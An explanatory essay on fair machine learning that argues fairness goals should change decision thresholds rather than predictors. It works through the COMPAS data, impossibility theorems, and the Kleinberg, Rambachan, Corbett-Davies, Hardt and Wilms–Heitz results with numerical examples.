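# Should fairness change the predictor or only the decision? The argument for leaving estimators alone in fair machine learning

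## What is the difference between a predictor and a decision rule?

Researchers in fair machine learning study how statistical predictions about people affect different social groups. Banks use such predictions to make loans, courts to set bail, and employers to hire. In most of these settings, a predictor first estimates how likely some outcome is for each person, and a decision rule then turns that estimate into a decision. Researchers disagree about which of the two should change to make the results fairer.

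A bank deciding whether to lend has records of past customers, including their income, their repayment history and whether they paid back what they borrowed. An *estimator* is the procedure that turns these records into a formula. Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, is one example. The resulting formula is the *predictor*. It gives each new applicant a probability of repaying, written f(x, g), where x is what the bank knows about the applicant and g is the applicant's group, such as race or sex. A predictor is *group-aware* if it uses g and *group-blind* if it doesn't. A *decision rule*, written d(f, g), then uses the prediction, and possibly the group, to decide whether to lend. The consequences come only after this decision, when the applicant gets the money or goes without and the bank gains or loses.

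The decision rule depends on things that the predictor leaves out. For a bank that wants only profit, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, derive the rule in a few lines. Let p be the predicted probability of repayment, α the profit on a loan that the customer repays, β the loss on one that goes bad, and γ what the bank would earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending has an expected value of pα − (1 − p)β, which beats the alternative when

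p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Suppose a good loan earns $1,000, a bad one loses $4,000, and the bank could earn $100 by using the money elsewhere. The bank should lend to anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds 4,100/5,000, or 82%. If a good loan earned $2,000 instead, the cut-off would fall to about 68%. The predictor would stay the same (ignoring that more expensive loans are harder to repay), but the bank would lend to more people, and perhaps to a different mix of groups. The bank could also use a *group-specific threshold*, lending at 82% in one group and at 75% in another.

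Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argued in *Algorithmic Fairness* that wanting fairness should never change which estimator is chosen, and so should not change the predictor. It may change how the predictions are used, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. They support this with a short theorem about a planner who values fairness.

On the opposing view, designers should build fairness into the model. They should judge a predictor by both its fairness and its accuracy, and be willing to trade some of one for the other. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, defends a version of this view in which the value of a predictive algorithm is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its fairness. Some engineers also favor this approach. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) describes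 a method by Wang and Chen that trains a predictor jointly for accuracy and for the fairness of the decisions it leads to.

### Fairness criteria and the COMPAS dispute

Both camps need some way to measure fairness, and the best-known quarrel in the field supplies the numbers. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that many American courts consult on bail, sentencing and parole. It gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will reoffend. Race is not among its inputs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes, so it is a group-blind predictor. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked up which of them had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats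 every score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and gives these counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The *measured outcome* here is a new arrest, but the *outcome of interest* to a judge is a new crime, and either can occur without the other.

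A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome. It is (1,369 + 532)/3,696, or 51%, for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

*Calibration* means that, within each group, about 70% of the people given a score of 70% have the outcome. COMPAS scores are not percentages, so the usual test is the weaker one of whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. In the table, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants in the higher-risk band had a new arrest, compared with 35% and 29% in the low-risk band. Each band combines several scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found COMPAS approximately calibrated on the full ten-point scale.

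*Demographic parity* holds when a rule selects the same share of each group. If selection means receiving the higher-risk label, COMPAS violates demographic parity, selecting 59% of one group and 35% of the other.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced *equalized odds*, a criterion that holds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each equal across groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome, here a new arrest, who get the positive label. It was 72% for black defendants and 52% for white defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who get the positive label. It was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

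ProPublica took that last gap as evidence of bias against black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled higher-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It appealed to predictive parity, which holds when the higher-risk label is right about equally often in both groups (the 63% and 59% above). *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in the cut-off dates inflated the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the base rates and predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not resolve the disagreement.

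The two sides were measuring different things, and no redesign of the score could have satisfied both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores in general, and the core of the matter takes only a little algebra. Suppose a score is calibrated. Then the average score in a group equals the group's base rate, p. Write a for the average score among members who have the outcome and b for the average among those who do not. It follows that

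p·a + (1 − p)·b = p, and therefore b/(1 − a) = p/(1 − p).

Under equalized odds, a and b are the same in both groups. The left side of the second equation is then the same in both groups, so the right side must be too, and the base rates are equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a = 1 and b = 0 and the left side is undefined. If the base rates differ and the predictor is imperfect, the two criteria cannot both hold, whether a computer or a person assigns the scores. Asking for both criteria only approximately helps little, because the data must then come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

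Chouldechova reached a parallel result for yes-or-no labels. If PPV is the share of positive labels that are right, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If both Broward County groups had a PPV of 60% and a TPR of 60%, the formula would still give a false positive rate of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, solely because their base rates differ.

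Both theorems concern a single output, but a lender or a court has two, the score and the decision. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates, provided that the data are informative enough, and they construct such a score for COMPAS. Hardt and colleagues instead leave the score unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group, with some randomization where necessary. Calibration then applies to the score f, and equalized odds to the decision d. The drawback is that two people with the same score may get different decisions because they belong to different groups. A court or a bank can choose to accept this drawback, and the impossibility theorem does not rule that out.

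### Three places to intervene

Researchers usually group the techniques for making such systems fairer by when they act. *Pre-processing* changes the data before training. *In-processing* changes the training itself, for example by adding a fairness constraint on the predictor. *Post-processing* leaves the predictor as it is and changes how its output is used, typically by setting group-specific thresholds.

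Under the 2018 thesis, post-processing is the only permissible response to a wish for fairness. A bank may still repair faulty records for the sake of accuracy. Reich and Vijaykumar's procedure is an awkward case. It starts with the most accurate score available and adjusts it so that a lender who applies one cut-off to everybody will have equal error rates in both groups. Training is unchanged, but the lender receives different predictions, which the thesis does not allow.

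A practical argument supports the same restriction. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that pre- and in-processing can produce fair decisions only if the modeler knows in advance what rule the decision-maker will apply. The bank above moved its cut-off from 82% to 68% for commercial reasons, and a model's selections may be balanced at the first cut-off but not at the second. This argument is weaker when one firm builds the whole system and fixes the cut-off permanently.

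A designer who builds fairness into the model and does it well may also arrive at much the same decisions as one who leaves the probabilities alone and moves the thresholds. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) considers every possible rule that turns a person's characteristics into a yes-or-no decision and identifies the rules on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other rule does better on fairness without doing worse for the decision-maker, or the reverse. For a broad class of fairness measures, these rules always apply group-specific thresholds to the probability of the outcome, whichever of the three techniques produced them. (Some measures call for selecting people *below* a threshold, which few would find fair.) In one of the paper's examples, an in-processing method ended up applying different thresholds to different groups without having group membership as an input.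 The result assumes, though, that somebody can estimate those probabilities well.

### One symbol for two things

Much of the literature obscures the choice between f and d by writing both with one symbol. Hardt and colleagues define demographic parity for a binary decision Ŷ and then, a page or two later, equalized odds for a predictor Ŷ. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, collects further cases, including a well-known paper by Kusner and colleagues that introduces Ŷ as a predictor and two pages later calls it "the actual decision of giving the loan". Scantamburlo and colleagues found equalized odds written with the symbol for a prediction in one paper and for a decision in another. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation"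 and proposed separate letters for the score and the decision.

The habit is understandable, because many machine-learning tasks end in a label, such as "creditworthy". If the bank lends to everyone with that label and to nobody else, the label and the decision coincide. But this fixes d from the start, so only f can be changed. Someone who finds unequal rates of Ŷ will then conclude that the model needs retraining, when a different threshold might have been enough. Hardt and colleagues do use a separate letter for the raw score when they discuss post-processing, which would be hard to describe without one.

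Using a single symbol for the predictor and the decision also obscures which of them a fairness test has tested. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, observe that the common fairness criteria in credit scoring assess a model together with a cut-off, so moving the cut-off can make the model look more or less fair even though no score changes. ProPublica's figures show the same effect. When ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled higher risk. When it counted only scores of 8 and above, they were three times as likely.

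The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of scholars who resist any sharp distinction between the fairness of an algorithm and the fairness of its likely use. Scantamburlo and colleagues do distinguish predictions from decisions, and conclude that only the whole system can be fair or unfair, because a prediction affects no one until somebody acts on it. Beigang also distinguishes them, but thinks that a separate moral standard applies to predictions. Neither Scantamburlo and colleagues' position nor Beigang's can be stated in a notation that uses Ŷ for both the prediction and the decision.

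## Why would a planner who values fairness still want the most accurate predictor?

The claim that fairness should not change the predictor can be stated as a theorem and proved in a few lines once the prediction and the decision have separate symbols. Kleinberg and colleagues set their version in college admissions. A planner, who chooses on behalf of society or the college, has K places to fill. A predictor f(x, g) estimates how well each applicant would do in college.

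### The 2018 theorem

The theorem compares two planners. The efficient planner cares only about how well the admitted students will do. Let φ(S) be the value she places on admitting a set of students S, such as the average grade she expects from them or the number she expects to graduate. The theorem requires φ to be *compatible* with the predictor f, which means that replacing an admitted student with one whose prediction is at least as high never lowers φ. The efficient planner can therefore do no better than to rank everybody by f and admit the top K.

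The equitable planner also wants minority students in the class. She maximizes φ(S) + γ(S), where γ depends only on the number of minority students in S and increases with it. According to the theorem, for some K₁ and K₀ that add up to K, she does best by admitting the K₁ minority applicants with the highest f and the K₀ other applicants with the highest f.

1. Let S be any class that maximizes φ + γ. Count its minority students, K₁, and its other students, K₀.
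2. Build a new class T. Give the K₁ minority places to the minority applicants with the highest f, and the K₀ other places to the other applicants with the highest f.
3. S and T have the same number of minority students, so γ(T) = γ(S).
4. Pick any cut-off. In each group, T has at least as many students above it as S does, because T takes the top of that group's list. The same then holds for both groups together, so T's sorted list is at least as high as S's at every position. By compatibility, φ(T) ≥ φ(S).
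5. T is therefore at least as good as S. Since S was already the best class available, T is a best class too.

The argument depends on the swap in step 2. However many minority students the planner wants, she should choose those with the best prospects, and to find them she needs the most accurate ranking she can get within the group. If she values fairness more, she raises K₁ but keeps the same ranking.

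Suppose she raised the predictions of minority applicants instead. Adding the same amount to each would keep their order and have the same effect as lowering their threshold. Adding different amounts could change the order, and some minority places would then go to applicants with worse prospects than the minority applicants she turned away. The levels of the predictions also matter, but only when she chooses K₁, because she then has to compare the next minority applicant with the last applicant admitted from the other group.

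A group-blind predictor also produces a ranking, but the planner should still want one that uses g. She can always ignore g if it turns out to be useless, so having it cannot leave her worse off. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, list several papers that prove versions of this argument, and add that it can fail when somebody else chooses the algorithm.

### An example with 60 places

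Suppose a college has 60 places and 150 applicants. Each applicant is strong either in tests or in school grades.

| | Applicants | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, test-strong | 60 | 0.8 |
| Group A, grade-strong | 40 | 0.5 |
| Group B, test-strong | 20 | 0.5 |
| Group B, grade-strong | 30 | 0.7 |

Strong tests are the better sign in group A, but strong grades are in group B. A group-aware predictor trained on enough data would recover the four probabilities in the table. A group-blind predictor can only average over the groups, so it gives every test-strong applicant (60 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.5)/80 = 0.725 and every grade-strong applicant (40 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.7)/70 = 0.586. These averages are correct for the pool as a whole, but they rank group B's test-strong applicants above its grade-strong applicants, whose probability is actually higher (0.7 compared with 0.5).

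Suppose the planner values a success in group B 1.2 times as much as one in group A, and she may set a separate threshold for each group. With the group-aware predictor, she values a grade-strong applicant from B at 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 and a test-strong applicant from A at 0.8. So she admits all 30 grade-strong applicants from B and fills the other 30 places with test-strong applicants from A. She can expect 21 successes from B and 24 from A, for a total of 45.

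With the group-blind predictor, the same planner values test-strong applicants from B at 1.2 × 0.725 = 0.87, test-strong applicants from A at 0.725 and grade-strong applicants from B at about 0.70. She admits the 20 test-strong applicants from B and 40 from A, and can expect 10 successes from B and 32 from A. Group B gets ten fewer places and 11 fewer successes than with the more accurate predictor. Counting each success in B as 1.2, this class is worth 44 to her, whereas 60 test-strong applicants from A would have been worth 48. Her preference for group B backfired because the predictor overestimates the success rate of B's test-strong applicants, which is only 0.5.

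The next table shows the expected successes, without the weight, for each number of places the college might reserve for group B.

| Places for group B | Successes, group-aware predictor | Successes, group-blind predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 10 | 47 | 45 |
| 20 | 46 | 42 |
| 30 | 45 | 41 |
| 40 | 42 | 40 |
| 50 | 39 | 39 |

Each row is an instance of step 2 of the proof. With 20 places for B, the group-aware predictor yields four more successes, all in group B. The two predictors tie only when the college admits nobody or everybody from B, because the ranking of B then doesn't affect who is admitted.

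In this example, the more accurate predictor benefits group B only if the planner also lowers the threshold for B. If the college used the group-aware predictor with a single threshold for everyone, it would fill all 60 places from group A. With the group-blind predictor and a single threshold, it would draw lots among the 80 test-strong applicants, and about 15 places would go to B. Under the group-aware predictor, the planner has to value successes in B at least 8/7 (about 1.14) times as much as successes in A before she admits anyone from B.

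### The test on college records

Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much blinding changes the ranking in real data, using the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988 (NELS), in which the US Department of Education followed a nationally representative sample of eighth-graders until 2000. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), an article on discrimination law, describes the test more fully. Their sample consists of 4,274 non-Hispanic white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college at some point. The inputs include high-school grades and scores on the survey's own achievement tests, since the public data contain no SAT or ACT scores. The outcome to predict was a college grade average below 2.75, or roughly "mostly B's". About 18% of the white students and 31% of the black students fell below that line.

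The researchers compared three predictors, all linear probability models, which apply ordinary linear regression to a yes-or-no outcome. The first never used race, and the second used it to make its predictions. The third used race only to adjust the inputs beforehand, so that black and white students had the same average test scores, grades and so on. This form of pre-processing might appeal to someone who thinks the gaps in the inputs result from unfairness.

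They then simulated a college that admits half the sample. The college ranks black and white applicants separately and admits black applicants in rank order until they make up a target share of the class. Varying the target gives each predictor a trade-off curve between the share of the class that is black and the share whose grade average falls below 2.75. Under all three predictors, a class with more black students also has more students with low grades, but for any given share of low grades, the race-aware predictor allows the largest share of black students. When 14% of the class falls below 2.75, black students make up 7% of it under the race-blind predictor, 11% under the pre-processed one and 19% under the race-aware one.

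The size of this gain is hard to judge. A class made up of half the sample would have about 2,370 students. If 19% of them were black, the class would include about 450 of the 469 black students in the sample, unless survey weights change the arithmetic. A college that admits nearly all black applicants hardly needs to rank them, so a better ranking should make little difference. The comparison is more informative at moderate targets, where the college rejects many black applicants. The sample also includes only people who went to college, so it leaves out applicants whom every college rejected.

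A second chart shows where the race-blind predictor goes wrong. The researchers sorted the black students into ten bands, from lowest to highest predicted risk of low grades, once with each predictor. Some students in the ninth band under the race-blind predictor were in the first under the race-aware one. A college using the race-blind predictor would have rejected these students and admitted other black students with worse prospects.

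Test scores and other high-school records predicted college grades differently for black and white students, but a race-blind model has to apply the same relationship to everyone. In the 2019 article, Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a firm that predicts its salespeople's future sales from their past sales and their managers' ratings. The managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest mark. A predictor without data on sex will use the ratings because they are informative for men, and will underestimate women's future sales as a result. If sex is included, the predictor will learn, given enough data, to ignore the ratings of women.

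Another example in the paper is closer to the COMPAS dispute. In an imaginary city, black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate, but half of all arrests of black residents are false, so black residents have twice as many arrests on their records. A race-blind predictor of who will fail to appear in court gives every arrest the same weight and therefore overstates the risk for black defendants. A race-aware predictor learns that an arrest is weaker evidence about a black defendant, and the overstatement disappears. In both examples, the bias is in an input. The paper does not claim that using the protected attribute will always help in this way.

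### From counting people to weighting outcomes

In Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, the same four economists and computer scientists replaced the count of minority students with a weight on outcomes. Their planner chooses t(g, x), the probability of admitting an applicant from group g with characteristics x, so as to maximize

Σ ψ_g · θ(g, x) · t(g, x) · P(g, x),

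where the sum runs over every combination of g and x. Here P(g, x) is the share of the population with that combination, and θ(g, x) is its average outcome of interest, such as its chance of success in college. The *welfare weight* ψ_g is the value of a good outcome for a member of group g relative to another. One reason for a larger weight is that members of a disadvantaged group may be worse off to begin with. The program has room for a fraction C of the population, so Σ t(g, x) · P(g, x) can be at most C.

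If the planner knew θ, she would admit people in descending order of ψ_g · θ until the program was full. Call the weighted value of the last person admitted λ. Apart from ties, she admits exactly those with ψ_g · θ > λ, which is the same as

θ(g, x) > λ/ψ_g.

The right-hand side is a group-specific threshold. In the example with 60 places, the last places went to test-strong applicants from group A, whose weight is 1, so λ is 0.8. The threshold is therefore 0.8 for group A and 0.8/1.2, about 0.67, for group B. Group B's grade-strong applicants are above their threshold at 0.7, but its test-strong applicants are below it at 0.5. The test-strong applicants from A are at their threshold, so the college picks 30 of the 60 by lot.

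In practice the planner has to estimate θ. She starts from prior beliefs, updates them on the training data D, and arrives at an expected value E[θ(g, x) | D] for every kind of applicant. The welfare weight is a fixed number, so it comes out of the expectation:

E[ψ_g · θ(g, x) | D] = ψ_g · E[θ(g, x) | D].

The planner can therefore estimate first and apply the weight afterwards. This is why, in the paper's Proposition 1, the best rule is to admit an applicant when E[θ(g, x) | D] exceeds a threshold τ(g), with ties settled to fill the program. Two planners with the same data and prior beliefs will calculate the same expected outcome for each applicant and differ only in their thresholds, however differently they value the groups. Rambachan and colleagues call this *equity irrelevance*. Neither planner would hide group membership from the predictor, remove other inputs, or impose a fairness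 constraint that made it less accurate.

The proposition is more general than the 2018 theorem in some respects. The planner's weights may depend on other characteristics, such as family income, in which case the thresholds depend on them too. The measured outcome may differ from the outcome of interest, if the planner has beliefs about how the two are related. The distribution of characteristics may differ between the groups in any way.

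The two versions differ, however, in what makes an admission valuable. The 2018 planner gains something from every minority student she admits, including one who later fails. Under the 2020 welfare function, a person who is certain to fail adds nothing, whatever the weight. In the example, a bonus of b for each person admitted from group B would lower B's threshold from 0.8 to 0.8 − b, while a welfare weight of w would lower it to 0.8/w. The college would begin to admit B's test-strong applicants once the bonus passed 0.3 or the weight passed 1.6, using the same predictor in both cases.

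Computer scientists, including Corbett-Davies and colleagues in 2017, had already derived group-specific thresholds by choosing a fairness criterion and looking for the best decisions that satisfied it. Rambachan and colleagues impose no such criterion and derive the thresholds from the planner's values alone.

### What the argument assumes

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues concede in a shorter companion paper, *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), that their results are "limited by their assumptions" and may not apply everywhere. Some of these assumptions are explicit, and others are implicit in the set-up.

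- One planner controls both the predictor and the decision rule. A regulator who oversees private firms has a different problem.
- She may use group membership twice, once to predict and once to set thresholds.
- She cares about who gets a place and how they fare. She attaches no value to the fairness of a prediction in itself, or to accuracy for its own sake.
- Her concern for fairness takes a particular form. In 2018 it is a preference for more minority students, and in 2020 it is a set of welfare weights, none of them negative. Equal error rates appear in neither.
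- People agree on the outcome that matters. Rambachan and colleagues call this assumption important, and ask whether the welfare at stake in a bail decision really depends only on misconduct by those released.
- Students add to the value of a class one at a time. Compatibility excludes a college that would take an oboist over a fifth violinist with better prospects, because its orchestra has no oboe. The 2020 welfare function excludes it too, since it simply adds up individual outcomes.
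- The number of places is limited, and the planner takes the limit as given.
- The decision rule leaves the applicants as they were. Nobody studies less, or decides to apply, because of the thresholds, and no student's success depends on who else gets in.
- Extra information is free, both to collect and to use.
- The 2018 paper considers only unbiased estimators, meaning those whose predictions would be right on average over many possible sets of training data. Many machine-learning methods deliberately accept some bias in return for less random error, so this restriction excludes them.
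- The 2020 paper drops that restriction but needs a planner who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. An ordinary predictor can stand in for her calculations only as the training data grow very large.
- The 2020 training data are a random sample of the population that the planner will screen, and she already knows how common each combination of characteristics is. A college that has grades only for the students it admitted does not have such a sample.

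Economists make several of these simplifying assumptions in most models of choice. The assumptions about group membership, the form of the planner's values and the quality of the estimates matter more, because each rules out a situation where she might have a reason to change the predictor.

### Two disciplines or two methods?

The economist Joshua Gans has turned the argument into a contrast between disciplines. In Gans (2025), *Algorithmic Fairness: A Tale of Two Approaches*, the computer-science approach is to choose a predictor f that solves

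minimize the average prediction error of f, subject to f being fair,

and the economic approach is to choose whom to admit so as to maximize the 2020 welfare function, subject to the number of places.

On this account, computer scientists treat fairness as a constraint on the predictor f, while economists put it in the objective as the weight ψ_g and use f only to estimate θ. Gans argues that the economic approach does at least as well as any predictor that satisfies the usual fairness constraints, because an accurate predictor with suitable thresholds can match or improve on the constrained predictor's results. This follows from the swap in the 2018 proof if "results" means the number of people selected from each group and their expected outcomes, though the individuals selected may differ.

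Gans supports the contrast with a decomposition from Rambachan and colleagues, in which the gap between two groups' average predictions is the sum of the gaps in their base rates, measurement error and estimation error. Better data and models can reduce the errors but cannot change the base rates. According to Gans, the computer-science approach tries to eliminate the whole gap, whereas economists reduce the errors and address base rates by setting thresholds.

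That description fits demographic parity when a designer imposes it on predictions, but not equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies no matter how much the base rates differ. The disciplines also aren't neatly divided, since Hardt and colleagues, who are computer scientists, leave the score alone and move the thresholds, as Gans recommends.

Gans supports his empirical claims much less well than his theory. He writes that moving to better algorithms with appropriate thresholds could improve both accuracy and fairness by 10–30%, and credits the figure to Liang and colleagues. He gives no source for a second range, 5–30%. He also names no studies for his claims that people override fairness-constrained systems more often, that such systems stagnate in health care, or that courts view the economic approach more favorably.

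Even the one figure with a named source, the 10–30% gain, is doubtful, because Liang and colleagues do not include it in their summary of the results. They present their work on data as an illustration, using records of 48,784 patients from one hospital study and 101,766 records of diabetes care. In the diabetes records, they found almost no conflict between accuracy and fairness to men and women. In the hospital records, a designer could narrow the gap between black and white patients' error rates mostly by making the predictions worse for both. In both datasets, using a different algorithm for each group did not substantially help a designer who wanted only the lowest total error or only equal error rates, but it did help designers who cared about both.

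## Does the result hold when fairness means equal selection or error rates?

Rambachan and colleagues' planner gives extra weight to good outcomes in one group. Much of the computer-science literature instead treats fairness as a constraint, under which a decision-maker may pursue any goal as long as selection rates or error rates are equal across groups.

The 2018 proof also works for demographic parity with almost no changes, because its swap keeps the number selected from each group the same. Equal error rates need a separate argument, because replacing weak candidates with strong ones raises a group's true positive rate and lowers its false positive rate. A rule with equal error rates before the swap will therefore usually have unequal ones after it.

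### Thresholds for bail

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, supplied one for bail decisions. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and d the probability that the court detains the defendant. Let c, a number between 0 and 1, be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. The *immediate utility* of a decision rule is the average of

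d · (p − c)

over all defendants. It leaves out long-term effects. With no fairness constraint, the court should detain everybody whose p exceeds c, whatever their group. Under demographic parity it has to detain the same share of each group, and it does best by detaining the riskiest members of each, which means a separate threshold for each group.

Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to group-specific thresholds, by an exchange argument. Suppose a court detains 100 members of a group whose risk is 20% and releases 200 members of the same group whose risk is 60%. Of the 100 detainees, 80 would have committed no violent crime. If the court instead releases them and detains the other 200, 80 of the new detainees (200 × 0.4) would have committed none. The false positive rate is unchanged, but detention now prevents 120 crimes instead of 20. The court holds 100 more people, so the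 net gain is 100 − 100c, which is positive because c is below 1. An exchange like this is possible whenever a rule detains lower-risk people and releases higher-risk people from the same group, so only a rule that applies a threshold within each group cannot be improved this way.

The argument also works when the court can detain only a fixed number of people, and when false positive rates may differ by up to a set amount. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) extends the analysis to other criteria, such as equal overall accuracy, and again finds a separate threshold for each group.

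These thresholds apply to p, the true probability given everything the court knows. A calibrated score is not enough, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with a hypothetical example. Suppose 20% of black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a score above 30%. An accurate score gives each black defendant 10%, 20% or 40%. A malicious designer ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. The score is calibrated in both groups and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court never detains a white defendant. A court that wants to be fair therefore has reason to require accurate predictions within every group.

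### What the constraints cost in Broward County

To estimate the loss from each constraint, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 defendants and predicted which of them would have a new arrest for a violent crime within two years. Their model did not use race, and adding it did not improve the ranking of defendants, whereas it made a large difference in the college records. They then simulated a court that detains 30% of defendants and compared the best rule under each constraint with a single threshold for everybody.

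| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also has drawbacks, since it would detain 40% of black defendants but 18% of white defendants. Among those with no new arrest for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

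All the rules in the table use the same predictor, so the extra crime comes from the constraint itself. The estimates depend on arrests, which can reflect heavier policing of some neighborhoods, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime than for minor offenses. They also point out that a court could reduce the harm without separate thresholds by collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision in the community.

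### Equalized odds and drawing lots

One threshold per group is usually not enough for equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues explain why using each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Equalized odds requires a lender to be at the same point on both groups' curves, but the curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender accepts everyone or no one.

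Suppose a lender can predict repayment better in group A than in group B. In B, a certain threshold gives loans to 60% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. In A, the threshold that accepts 20% of defaulters accepts 75% of repayers, which is too many. The lender can get down to 60% by mixing two other thresholds:

| Threshold in group A | Repayers accepted | Defaulters accepted |
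|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45% | 5% |
| Lax | 90% | 50% |
| Lax for a random third of applicants, strict for the rest | 60% | 20% |

Applicants from A who score between the two thresholds now have a one-in-three chance of getting a loan. The lender draws lots among them even though it knows that some are safer than others. If it had to equalize only the true positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues call *equal opportunity*, it could use one fixed threshold per group instead of drawing lots.

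Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would keep under different fairness criteria, assuming it profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduces profit because the lender has to treat every group as if it were as hard to predict as the hardest one. Hardt and colleagues see some merit in this because the lender can recover the lost profit by learning to predict that group better.

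They also prove a more general result. For any fairness criterion that depends only on people's outcomes, groups and decisions, there is a best decision rule satisfying it that needs only the most accurate possible score and the person's group.

The proof starts with any rule that satisfies the criterion, even one from a model with fairness built in. It then constructs a new rule, which gives each applicant the decision that the original rule would give a randomly chosen person with the same group and score. Everyone in a group with the same score has the same probability of the outcome, so each combination of outcome, group and decision occurs as often as before. The new rule is therefore as fair as the original and has the same expected loss, but it uses only the score and the group.

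The result covers demographic parity, equalized odds and many other criteria, but not those that refer to further characteristics, such as treating similar people similarly. It also assumes the best possible score. For equalized odds and equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues bound the extra loss from using a worse score. Suppose each error has a loss between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two scores' true or false positive rates at any threshold in any group. The best fair rule derived from the available score then has an expected loss at most 2√2 · δ higher than that of the ideal fair rule. If no rate differs by more than one percentage point, the extra loss is below 0.03.

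### The Pareto frontier

Wilms and Heitz study every degree of fairness, from none to complete, and a wider range of fairness measures. They describe a decision with two *utility matrices*, one for the decision-maker and one for the people affected, which give the value of each combination of decision and outcome. The decision-maker must prefer to select people who have the outcome and to reject those who don't. The other matrix may contain any numbers. One of their examples would suit a drug that can save patients who have a disease but causes severe side effects in those who do not:

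| | Value to the hospital | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, has the disease | 1 | 1 |
| Treated, does not have it | −0.5 | −1 |
| Not treated | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that a patient has the disease, treatment is worth 1.5p − 0.5 to the hospital and 2p − 1 to the patient. The hospital would like to treat every patient with p above 33%, but patients benefit on average only when p is above 50%.

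A fairness score then compares the average value of the decisions to members of each group. The score may be the gap between the groups' averages, which the designer tries to narrow, or the worse-off group's average, which she tries to raise. If being selected is worth 1 to everyone and being rejected is worth 0, the gap is the difference in selection rates, and closing it gives demographic parity. The average includes only people who have the outcome when the score is based on true positive rates, and only those selected when it is based on positive predictive value.

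Their proof that the Pareto frontier consists of group-specific thresholds on p, with no drawing of lots, has two steps.

1. Consider a single group, and hold the average value to its members fixed. If a rule is not a threshold, there are two levels of p at which the decision-maker can adjust her decisions so that the effects on the group's average cancel out and her own utility rises. So the best rule for her is a threshold.
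2. The fairness score depends only on the groups' averages. If a rule is not a threshold in some group, she can replace it there with a threshold that gives the same average. Fairness stays the same and her utility rises, so the original rule was not on the frontier.

Because the theorem compares all possible decision rules, pre-, in- and post-processing have the same frontier. Its position depends only on the two matrices, the fairness score and how p is distributed within each group. An auditor who can estimate those distributions can therefore measure how far a system falls short of the frontier without a good predictor for individuals, though reaching the frontier still requires one.

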